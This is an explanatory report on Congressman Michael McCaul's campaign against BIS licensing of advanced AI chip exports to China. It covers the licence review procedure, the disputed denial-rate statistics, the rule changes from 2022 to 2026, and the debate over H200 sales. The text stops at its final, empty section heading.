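# Michael McCaul on AI Chip Export Controls and US–China Technology Competition

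## Who is Michael McCaul, and how does the United States control exports of AI chips?

Michael McCaul is a Republican congressman from Texas who wants the United States to keep more of its advanced technology from China, including the chips that train and run AI models. He sees AI as a contest that affects military power. On 2 December 2026, the Texas radio station KPRC AM 950 reported that he had called the American chip designer Nvidia's sales to China "borderline treason" (*McCaul Calls Chip Sales To China Borderline Treason*, 2026).

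McCaul, a former federal prosecutor, entered the House of Representatives in 2005. He became the senior Republican on its Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2019, led the House Republicans' China Task Force in 2020, and chaired the committee from January 2023 to January 2025. Brian Mast of Florida succeeded him, and McCaul is now chairman emeritus. He did not run for re-election in 2026 and leaves Congress in January 2027.

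### What the committee can and cannot do

House rules give the Foreign Affairs Committee jurisdiction over export controls, so it oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even though BIS is part of the Commerce Department. BIS writes and enforces US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. It gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law to which members often attach other bills.

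ECRA lets BIS issue binding rules without first publishing a draft and taking comments, as agencies usually must. In return, under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* and the section that follows it, the President must give the two committees in charge, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, advance notice of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons. BIS must also show a committee its licence files "upon the request of the chairman or ranking minority member" (the senior member from the smaller party). McCaul held one or the other of those posts for six years, but a chairman emeritus has no such right. Democrats use the power too. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, demanded records on the enforcement of chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

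The files are harder to publish than to obtain, because no committee or member may disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. Mast published a large batch anyway on 19 November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the release as an exercise of his own authority and did not mention a vote. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 through May 2026. An approval only permits a sale, so the figure does not show how many chips arrived. BIS did not necessarily refuse the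 other 2.5 million, since an application can also be pending or returned to the company without a decision.

A chair can also hold hearings and move bills, and McCaul has done both, but no chair can decide whether to grant a licence. In a few cases BIS must notify Congress 30 days before it issues one, but this does not give Congress a veto. These cases include sensitive exports to countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism. The regulations list Iran, North Korea and Syria as such countries, but not China.

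### One application, step by step

Suppose a US company wants to ship Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to a cloud provider in China. The company first has to work out whether it needs an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer.

Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on the item. The Commerce Control List is the BIS list of items that may need a licence because of what they can do. Goods that fall under BIS rules but are not on the list carry the label EAR99 and usually need no licence. The H200 is on the list and counts as an advanced AI chip, which is a processor powerful enough at training or running large AI models to fall under US controls. A company that is unsure how to classify a product can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

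Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and bodies, and exports to them need licences that exports to other buyers would not. A listing covers only the named firm and its named subsidiaries, so related businesses can fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says that Huawei, a listed Chinese company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers. BIS later wrote a rule to cover the affiliates of certain listed firms, then suspended it for a year, according to its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

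The gap matters less for advanced AI chips, because any company headquartered in China needs a licence whether or not it is on the Entity List. BIS can also act on a single exporter without a public rule by sending an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for certain exports.

Our company needs a licence, so it applies to BIS. BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on licensing procedure, gives the government 90 days from the day BIS registers the application to decide it or send it to the President. BIS has nine days to check the paperwork and either act on the application itself or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the legal basis, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

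*Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that BIS did not give the other departments that review licence applications ready access to all the relevant information. Officials in those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions after everyone had agreed to them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

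If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder:

| Who decides | How | Time to decide | Time for a dissenting department to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair alone, after hearing the departments | 14 days | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
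| The President | Final decision | No limit in the regulation | None |

The nine days, the 30 days and the time in the table add up to exactly 90 days. A case can take longer, because BIS describes the 14 days as an average on its page about the *Operating Committee (OC)*. The clock also stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates terms, and while US officials check that the buyer is who it claims to be. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal and the head of the department must sign later ones, so a department that loses at the first level has to decide whether the shipment is worth its leaders' time.

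BIS can approve an application, deny it, or return it without action. An approval usually covers only the named items, buyer and use, and BIS can revoke the licence later without notice. Before denying an application, BIS sends a letter stating its intent to deny and its reasons, and allows 20 days for a reply. Under Part 750, BIS can return an application without approving or denying it when the application has a crucial defect that BIS cannot get corrected. A company that applies again starts a new 90-day period.

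BIS also sets the standard that reviewers apply to license applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is good reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no leaning either way. Much of the argument about AI chips since 2022 has been about which standard should apply to which chips and buyers.

### The AI chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, the United States mostly restricted exports to particular companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, and in 2020 BIS extended its controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology or equipment. It did this through the foreign-produced direct product rule, which is why US export law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan.

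On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from restricting particular companies to restricting the technology itself, with controls on China's access to advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. The rule covered Nvidia's two leading AI chips of the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, and got them under the limit by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

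BIS closed that opening a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023. The new test was based on a chip's total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and on its performance density, which is that performance per unit of chip area. Giving a chip a slower link therefore no longer helped. The update also required licences for exports to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, even when the chips were going somewhere else. Nvidia responded by designing another chip, the H20.

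By then the worry had moved to third countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners could buy freely.
- Most other countries could buy through approved data centres, up to a cap on total computing power.
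- China, Russia and North Korea were among the countries that faced a presumption of denial.

The rule also controlled the weights, or learned numbers, that make up the most advanced closed AI models. Industry and several US partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, which confused exporters.

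The United States tightened and then loosened its policy on direct sales to China in the same year. BIS told Nvidia in the spring that the H20 needed a licence. In August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

The bigger change came on 15 January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review when the buyer is in China or Macau. The ceiling is a total processing performance of 21,000, with a separate limit on memory speed. An exporter has to meet a list of conditions:

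- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and no American customer may wait longer because of the export.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

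The new standard covers only chips that go directly from the United States to China or Macau. An H200 for a Chinese firm's data centre in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, while the same chip for the firm's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. With the status of the Diffusion Rule unresolved, some exporters doubted that the licence requirement for Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries still applied. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, according to the trade-law note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

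A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one from a data centre abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, targets this practice. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will review these applications case by case. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12 million. About 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling would reach it, a small cluster by industry standards. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

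The same rule deals with diversion, in which a lawfully exported item ends up with a buyer or country that was not allowed to receive it. BIS judged the risk too high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips there. American companies and the companies they own can receive the chips without one if the exporter files reports. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make chips for foreign designers and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

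According to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its issuance, which is an odd statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds exporters while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already selling Chinese companies more than the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

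## What did McCaul say was wrong at the export-control bureau, and does the evidence bear him out?

McCaul's main charge is that BIS approves almost everything companies ask to send to China, even to firms on the Entity List, because it sits inside a department that promotes exports. The evidence he gathered over four years supports him on several points, especially how slowly BIS answers Congress and how little it can check inside China. The statistic he used most, that BIS denied less than 1% of licences, is roughly accurate but misleading.

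### Four years of asking for the files

The campaign began under a Republican president. On 9 November 2020 McCaul asked Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, for quarterly data on licence applications under several China-related rules: who had applied, what they wanted to send, who would receive it and what BIS had decided. BIS replied in May 2021 with figures for only two buyers, the telecoms company Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November*, BIS had called the data too difficult and time-consuming to compile, and then much of it appeared in a Reuters article.

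In October 2021, the committee voted to release the Huawei and SMIC figures. In January 2023, as the new chair, McCaul (2023) sent Ross's successor, Gina Raimondo, a list of six requests that BIS had ignored or answered only in part, and threatened to compel a response. A second batch of figures arrived on 31 January, covering every Chinese company on the Entity List but only for the first three months of 2022.

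The Bureau of Industry and Security published totals for 2018 to 2023 in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). It explained that its staff had to extract such data largely by hand from a system designed mainly in 2006. That may well be true, but the law entitled McCaul to the files, and he waited more than three years for a full set of totals.

### Did BIS deny less than 1% of licences?

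The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Urges BIS to Provide Legally Required Documents Before Hill Testimony* claims that BIS denied less than 1% of applications for Huawei and SMIC and approved $100 billion worth. The law firm Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives the underlying counts.

The table compares them with three later sets of figures. The early 2022 counts come from the South China Morning Post's *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023), and the six-year totals come from BIS. The rates for China as a whole come from Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden (reported by Reuters; Shepardson, 2023), and from testimony by his assistant secretary for licensing (Kendler, 2023).

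| Applications | Decided | Approved | Formally denied | Denied, returned or revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, November 2020 to April 2021 | 163 | 113 | 2 | 30.7% |
| SMIC, same period | 206 | 188 | 1 | 8.7% |
| All Chinese firms on the Entity List, January to March 2022 | 242 | 192 | 19 | 20.7% |
| All Chinese firms on the Entity List, 2018 to 2023 | 3,934 | 2,641 | Not given separately | 32.9% |
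| All of China, fiscal year 2022 | Not given | 69.9% | Not given separately | 30.1% |
| All of China, calendar year 2022 | 5,064 | About 74% | Not given separately | About 26% |

The published Huawei numbers do not add up. Foley Hoag gives a total of 169 applications, but 113 approvals, 48 returns and 2 denials make 163, leaving six with no stated outcome. The 69.3% approval rate is a share of 163, while the 28.4% return rate is a share of 169. The discrepancy hardly affects McCaul's claim, since two denials are 1.2% of either total. He was therefore wrong about Huawei alone, but right about SMIC (0.5%) and about the two together (3 in 369, or 0.8%). The denied applications were worth $57,408,002 for Huawei and $57,408,000 for SMIC, so BIS may have counted a single application under both companies because it named both.

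The claim misleads because it leaves out the 48 Huawei applications that BIS returned without action. None of those produced a licence, but they were not all refusals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) lists the possible reasons for a return, which include missing documents and an applicant who cannot be reached. Two of the reasons mean that the exporter did not need a BIS licence. Applicants can also ask for their applications back, and Foley Hoag suspects that some do so when they see that BIS is against them. Huawei's real refusal rate is therefore between 1.2% and 30.7%. According to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021), BIS also complained that the figures left out pending applications that it was going to deny.

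Suppliers to SMIC, a blacklisted company, were approved more often than suppliers to China in general, partly because their applications covered less sensitive goods. A supplier to an ordinary Chinese buyer mostly needs a licence for items on the Commerce Control List, which tend to be sensitive, while a supplier to an Entity List company may need one for anything, including EAR99 items. *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (Freifeld and Alper, 2021) reported that 80 of the 113 Huawei approvals and 121 of the 188 SMIC approvals were for non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because of the buyer. The other 100 approvals were for more sensitive goods.

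The other reason is that the Trump administration had written lenient policies for both companies. The presumption of denial covered only items that could support 5G in Huawei's case, and only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a more advanced chip) in SMIC's. At a hearing in February 2023, Estevez told McCaul that the Entity List "is not a blanket embargo", according to WTTL's *McCaul Leans In on BIS Coddling Chinese*. McCaul answered, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), that Estevez had the authority to change those policies and start denying licences. But Estevez could not do it alone, because modifying an entry on the list takes a unanimous vote of four departments, as McCaul's own staff later said.

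Kendler told the committee that approval rates look high because companies do not waste time on applications they expect to lose. She is surely right, but this does not help BIS as much as she suggested. If exporters know the policy and apply only for what it allows, a high approval rate shows that the policy is clear, but doesn't show whether it is too loose. Judging that requires knowing what was in the shipments. BIS has offered some harmless examples from the Huawei approvals, such as office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors. But 115 of the 192 licences from early 2022 included controlled technology, although the Commerce Control List also contains items that usually go to China without a licence.

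The dollar figures are a poor guide too. The Huawei and SMIC approvals came to about $103 billion and the early 2022 approvals to more than $23 billion, but these are exporters' estimates of what they might ship, generally over four years. Freifeld and Alper reported the Commerce Department as saying that companies use only about half of all licences. The Huawei total also includes foreign-made consumer goods that BIS had not controlled before August 2020. McCaul's staff put controlled exports shipped to China under licence in 2021 at $1.5 billion, while BIS approved $222 billion in licences involving Chinese Entity List companies that year. That gap is enormous, although the two figures do not measure the same trade, because the $1.5 billion leaves out EAR99 and foreign-made goods.

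The figures McCaul released in 2021 and 2023 all predate the AI chip controls that BIS imposed in October 2022. They are evidence of how BIS handled licences for blacklisted companies, not of how many AI chips it let China buy.

### The 90-day review

In January 2023, McCaul promised a "90-day review" of BIS, partly to decide whether the Commerce Department should keep running export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the review on 7 December, almost eleven months later. On 12 December, Kendler and the assistant secretary for enforcement, Axelrod (2023), defended the bureau before a subcommittee.

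McCaul's staff argued that BIS wins too many disputes with other departments, because the chair of the Operating Committee is a BIS official who can overrule the other members. From fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2019, the committee split on 412 applications, and the chair went against the majority in 60 of them. McCaul wanted the committee to decide every case by majority vote.

Sixty cases in three years is not many, and because the review does not separate approvals from denials, some of the overruled majorities may have wanted to approve. McCaul's staff replied that few cases go higher because a department has only five days to appeal, too little time for a complicated application. The departments appealed 61 times in those three years. GAO's 2025 finding that the other departments had poor access to information gives the charge some support.

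McCaul's second complaint was that neither ECRA nor the regulations define "presumption of denial". The review describes an application to export controlled technology to a company placed on the Entity List for its part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The State Department objected, but Commerce and Defense argued that the export had nothing to do with the reason for the listing, and BIS granted the licence. McCaul wanted the phrase to mean denial in essentially every case and to apply to everything a listed company might buy. The example supports his point that the phrase is vague, but it gives weaker support to his proposal to let departments vote, since Defense favoured approval.

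He also wanted BIS to refuse all exports to China of items it controls for national security reasons. His staff reasoned that stopping this trade would cost little because it made up only about 1% of US exports to China. BIS responds that if a Chinese buyer can get a comparable product from another country, a US ban does little except hurt the American seller. Kendler quoted a former head of the bureau who compared such controls to "damming half the river". How far this objection applies depends on the product, but McCaul's proposal made no exception for goods that are easy to buy elsewhere.

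His complaint about subsidiaries is easier to verify. SenseTime, a Chinese maker of AI surveillance systems, told investors that the BIS listing had not had "any material adverse impact", and its lawyer concluded that the restrictions applied only to the Beijing unit. McCaul asked BIS to list whole corporate groups, or at least to follow the Treasury Department, whose sanctions also cover companies at least 50% owned by a sanctioned party. The affiliates rule that BIS later wrote and suspended was similar.

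BIS has described EAR99 items as low-technology consumer goods. McCaul's staff pointed to Lam Research, which makes some of the world's most advanced chip-making machines and told investors in 2020 that it needed no licences to sell anything in China. They also noted that Russian weapons used in Ukraine contain many EAR99 parts. McCaul wanted BIS to review the EAR99 category and move sensitive items onto the Commerce Control List.

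ECRA already requires BIS to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies for control, but according to the review, BIS had identified no foundational ones. Kendler replied that BIS had identified 46 technologies under that section of the law and controlled 45 of them together with other countries. Her figure does not rebut the criticism, because BIS had stopped labelling technologies as emerging or foundational.

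The strongest part of the review deals with end-use checks, visits in which US officials confirm that an item is where the exporter said it would be. In China, these checks depend on a classified 2004 agreement. US officials must request a visit within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in other countries, and the Chinese government must agree to each one. From 2016 to 2021, US officials made an average of 55 checks a year in China, while about 4,000 licences were active. McCaul wanted Commerce to renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports further.

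Axelrod conceded the problem but said BIS had found a way to deal with it. He testified that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. BIS then announced that if a government did not permit a check within 60 days, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. It completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year. The threat worked, but 130 checks is only about 3% of 4,000 licences, and BIS still needed China's consent.

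The two sides also disagreed about the $300 million fine BIS imposed on Seagate, an American company that sold hard drives to Huawei without a licence. Axelrod cited it as the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS history. McCaul's staff noted that the illegal sales exceeded $1 billion and worried that companies would treat such fines as a cost of doing business. McCaul asked Congress to make criminal cases easier to bring by changing the requirement to prove that a violation was wilful.

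### SMIC and Huawei

McCaul had wanted tighter controls on SMIC since December 2020, when he and Senator Marco Rubio objected to the words "uniquely required" in its listing. Many chip-making tools can produce both older and newer chips, so they are not uniquely required for the newer ones, and SMIC could keep buying them. McCaul and Rubio proposed changing the words to "capable of producing" and setting the cut-off at 16 nanometres. In October 2022 BIS adopted a similar cut-off for all of China.

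On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made. McCaul and Gallagher (2023), the latter then chair of the House select committee on China, responded on 6 October with a letter to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. They made four demands:

- BIS should update the October 2022 chip rules and close the ways around them.
- The government should put full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, which would cut both off from US technology and the US financial system.
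- BIS should require a licence to provide cloud computing to companies in China.
- BIS should move companies to the Entity List automatically when they miss the deadline for an end-use check.

BIS released its updated rules 11 days later, though it had already been working on them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 only partly meets the demand on cloud computing, since it covers shipments of chips to data centres but not the computing service itself. The letter's last demand overstated the existing policy. Axelrod's version says BIS "may" list a company after the deadline, so BIS did not break its own rule by declining to.

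Kendler's defence of the chip controls that December was weak. She told the subcommittee that SMIC had removed 14-nanometre production from the services listed on its website, and offered this as a sign that the controls were working. By then SMIC's 7-nanometre chip had been on sale in Huawei's phone for more than three months.

In March 2024 McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had broken US law by making it. Estevez answered "potentially, yes" and would not discuss any investigation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*.

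McCaul went further on 4 November 2024, calling SMIC's progress "a smoking gun" in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (McCaul, 2024). He argued that BIS reviewed licences for SMIC's most advanced plant, SMIC South, under a presumption of denial while approving the same equipment for a neighbouring plant. A bridge for moving silicon wafers connected the two. He asked BIS to inspect every SMIC site in China and, if Beijing refused a full audit, to pause all the company's licences until the administration could certify to Congress that no diversion was taking place.

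The 7-nanometre chip does not prove that SMIC moved equipment between plants in breach of its licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the American equipment used to make it had reached SMIC before BIS tightened its controls on chip-making tools in 2023. But SMIC may have broken the law even if it bought every machine legally, because the 2020 rule on foreign-made chips for Huawei also applied to it. McCaul's remedy also accounts for the weakness in the inspection system, since it would stop the licences if China refused inspections. The Commerce Department said only that it would respond to him through the appropriate channels.

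### Staff and money

McCaul blamed the bureau's culture more than its budget, but his own review describes an agency without the means to do its job. A former BIS official told McCaul's staff that the bureau had just one employee proficient in Mandarin. The review also cites a think tank's finding that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) states that BIS "is understaffed and lacks resources".

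The review criticised BIS's 2024 budget request as too small for the bureau's problems, yet the review's only proposal for raising money was to let BIS charge fees on some licences, such as those for Entity List companies. BIS wanted Congress to pay for a new licensing system. McCaul's staff also complained that BIS still lacked language and technical skills after receiving $22.1 million in 2022. But Congress had provided that money for temporary staff to handle extra work caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so BIS was unlikely to hire many China specialists with it. Axelrod said the money had helped to place enforcement officers in Finland and Taiwan and an analyst in Canada.

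Several of McCaul's remedies would add to BIS's workload. Applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, largely because BIS had added Huawei and SMIC. In 2022 the average China application took about 90 days, compared with 43 for other countries. Listing whole corporate groups and controlling more EAR99 items would bring in more applications, and each would need officials who understood the product and the buyer. Near-automatic denials would eventually discourage companies from applying, but application fees would then raise little money.

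## Why does McCaul call AI a security contest, and what does he say about selling chips to China?

McCaul believes that AI will decide which country has the stronger military, that China is short of the chips it needs, and that Chinese companies share what they have with the army. He concludes that selling advanced AI chips to China arms an adversary, and that American companies should therefore give up the revenue. He has argued this since at least 2023, but he was slower to apply it to President Trump's chip sales than he now suggests.

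### AI and military power

In 2023 the heads of several American chip companies went to Washington to argue for weaker export controls, but McCaul wanted tighter ones. He said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* that the White House "must put national security ahead of commercial interests". When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules that October, he said in the committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023) that AI chips could "supercharge weapons and state surveillance".

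He made the case at more length on 22 May 2024, when his committee voted 43 to 3 to approve the ENFORCE Act, his bill to let BIS control exports of AI systems, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). In remarks the committee published, he compared AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and said AI would determine whether America stayed the leading superpower or China eclipsed it. He added that whoever sets the rules for using AI "will win this great power competition", but did not say what those rules should be.

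McCaul said in the same speech that governments could use AI for "surveillance and oppression", which is about as close as he comes to discussing the dangers of AI itself. His main statements on AI and chip exports do not mention accidents or people losing control of AI systems. Someone worried about those risks might also want to keep chips from China, but would probably want limits on American AI companies too. McCaul, however, promised that his bill would not stifle American innovation.

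Few people in the chip debate deny that AI matters militarily. Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that advanced AI computing enables "novel military capabilities" and that denying it to adversaries is a matter of national security. He then said he had copied the passage word for word from the Trump administration.

McCaul's examples are weaker than his general point. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China*, he pointed to the Chinese spy balloon, which reportedly carried American technology that anyone could buy. He told Fox News that American parts had also gone into China's hypersonic missile. But he did not claim that either contained an AI chip, and an H200 is designed for data centres, not missiles. China's army could use it to train a model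 to pick targets or find software flaws, for example, but the balloon is not evidence for or against that happening.

### Does China need American chips?

Withholding chips hurts China only if it cannot make or buy something as good. Some of the best evidence that it cannot comes from congressional testimony by Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies, and in October he called for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors. In December Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. Spending on that scale suggests that China has not yet closed the gap.

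Members of Congress wrote in a letter published by Rep. Amo's office that China would not have a chip with the H200's processing power before 2028. They also wrote that this kept China more than two years behind in AI development. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a country with worse chips can make up some of the difference with better software or more chips.

Two experts disagreed before a House subcommittee in May 2025 about whether the controls had slowed Chinese AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said the controls had at least "the signs of being a huge success". DeepSeek had trained its model on chips it bought legally in 2023, before BIS restricted them, and its chief executive had since named access to chips as the company's biggest limitation. Benjamin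 Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the controls "utterly" futile, because Chinese companies got around them through loopholes, third countries and subsidiaries.

Jensen's evidence that the controls leak is compatible with Toner's evidence that they still hurt China. The amount of smuggling is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the high end of that range is below the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China. If the chip shortage is as serious as Xi and DeepSeek's chief executive suggest, licensed sales on that scale could relieve it much more than smuggling did.

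### Can the United States sell only to civilians?

McCaul does not think selling only to civilian customers solves the problem. In his May 2024 remarks, he cited the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had reported that China was using commercial AI advances to prepare its military for a war with Taiwan. China's "military-civil fusion" strategy also aims to break down the barriers between its companies and its armed forces.

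He also doubts that the government can track the buyers. At the export-control hearing where he mentioned the balloon, he said a sanctioned company could change its name overnight, and asked Estevez why controlling a whole sector was better. Estevez replied that sector-wide control was "way more effective".

The Trump administration's answer is its conditions for H200 licences, which also bar buyers from using the chips for military purposes. Nvidia said that selling to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department "strikes a thoughtful balance", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Brian Mast, McCaul's successor as chair, also defended the conditions, telling Democrats that BIS would approve no chips for a military end user, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales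 of Nvidia’s H200*.

Pottinger told the same hearing that the ban on military use would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to enforce. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, noted that the rule relies on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their own customers. BIS's end-use checks in China are weak, which supports both points.

The licence data that Mast released in November 2026 show that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Together, these are about a quarter of all the chips approved. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD.

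This looks bad for BIS, but the Defense Department listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Being listed does not by itself block exports or prove that Tencent would give the army its chips. Still, the Defense Department also reviews licence applications, so it had a chance to object. If the government can approve a buyer and then call it a military company within the same year, McCaul has good reason to doubt the vetting.

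### The case for selling

David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, made the opposite argument to McCaul's. He argued that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will buy Huawei's, and Huawei will use the money and experience to catch up. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," he said in July 2025, as The National (2025) reported. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters (2025) that America wins when the world builds on its technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, which makes it harder for Huawei to win over Nvidia's Chinese customers.

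Pottinger called this a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for eight years before the 2022 controls, so it plainly wanted its own chips whether or not it could buy Nvidia's. That is a strong reply but an incomplete one, because chipmakers need customers as well as subsidies, and the controls may have sent Chinese chipmakers some customers that would have preferred Nvidia.

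China's response then undercut Sacks's argument, because the United States can't make China dependent on chips that Beijing keeps out. On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, Sacks said "they're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In January, Nextgov cited a Reuters report that Chinese customs officers were refusing to let the chips in and that officials had told companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary. These reports also weaken McCaul's charge, since chips that never reach China can't help arm it. Still, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips, which suggests that Chinese companies wanted far more than their government wanted them to buy.

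Nvidia says that sales to China also support American jobs and manufacturing, and revenue from China can help pay for research on the next generation of chips. Losing that revenue is a reasonable concern for the industry but a weak one for Nvidia, which was worth about $4.6 trillion at the start of 2026. Trump also wanted 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales for the government, which would leave less for research.

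A better argument for the sales is that the United States gets something in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that allowing sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was part of negotiations on rare earths, and Sacks described it as part of a wider trade deal, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). American weapons makers need rare earths, and China dominates the supply. McCaul's rule that security comes before commerce does not settle this case, because the United States has a security interest both in withholding the chips and in obtaining the minerals. Settling it would require comparing the military value of the chips to China with that of the minerals to the United States, which McCaul has not done in his main statements.

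### What McCaul said when Trump allowed the sales

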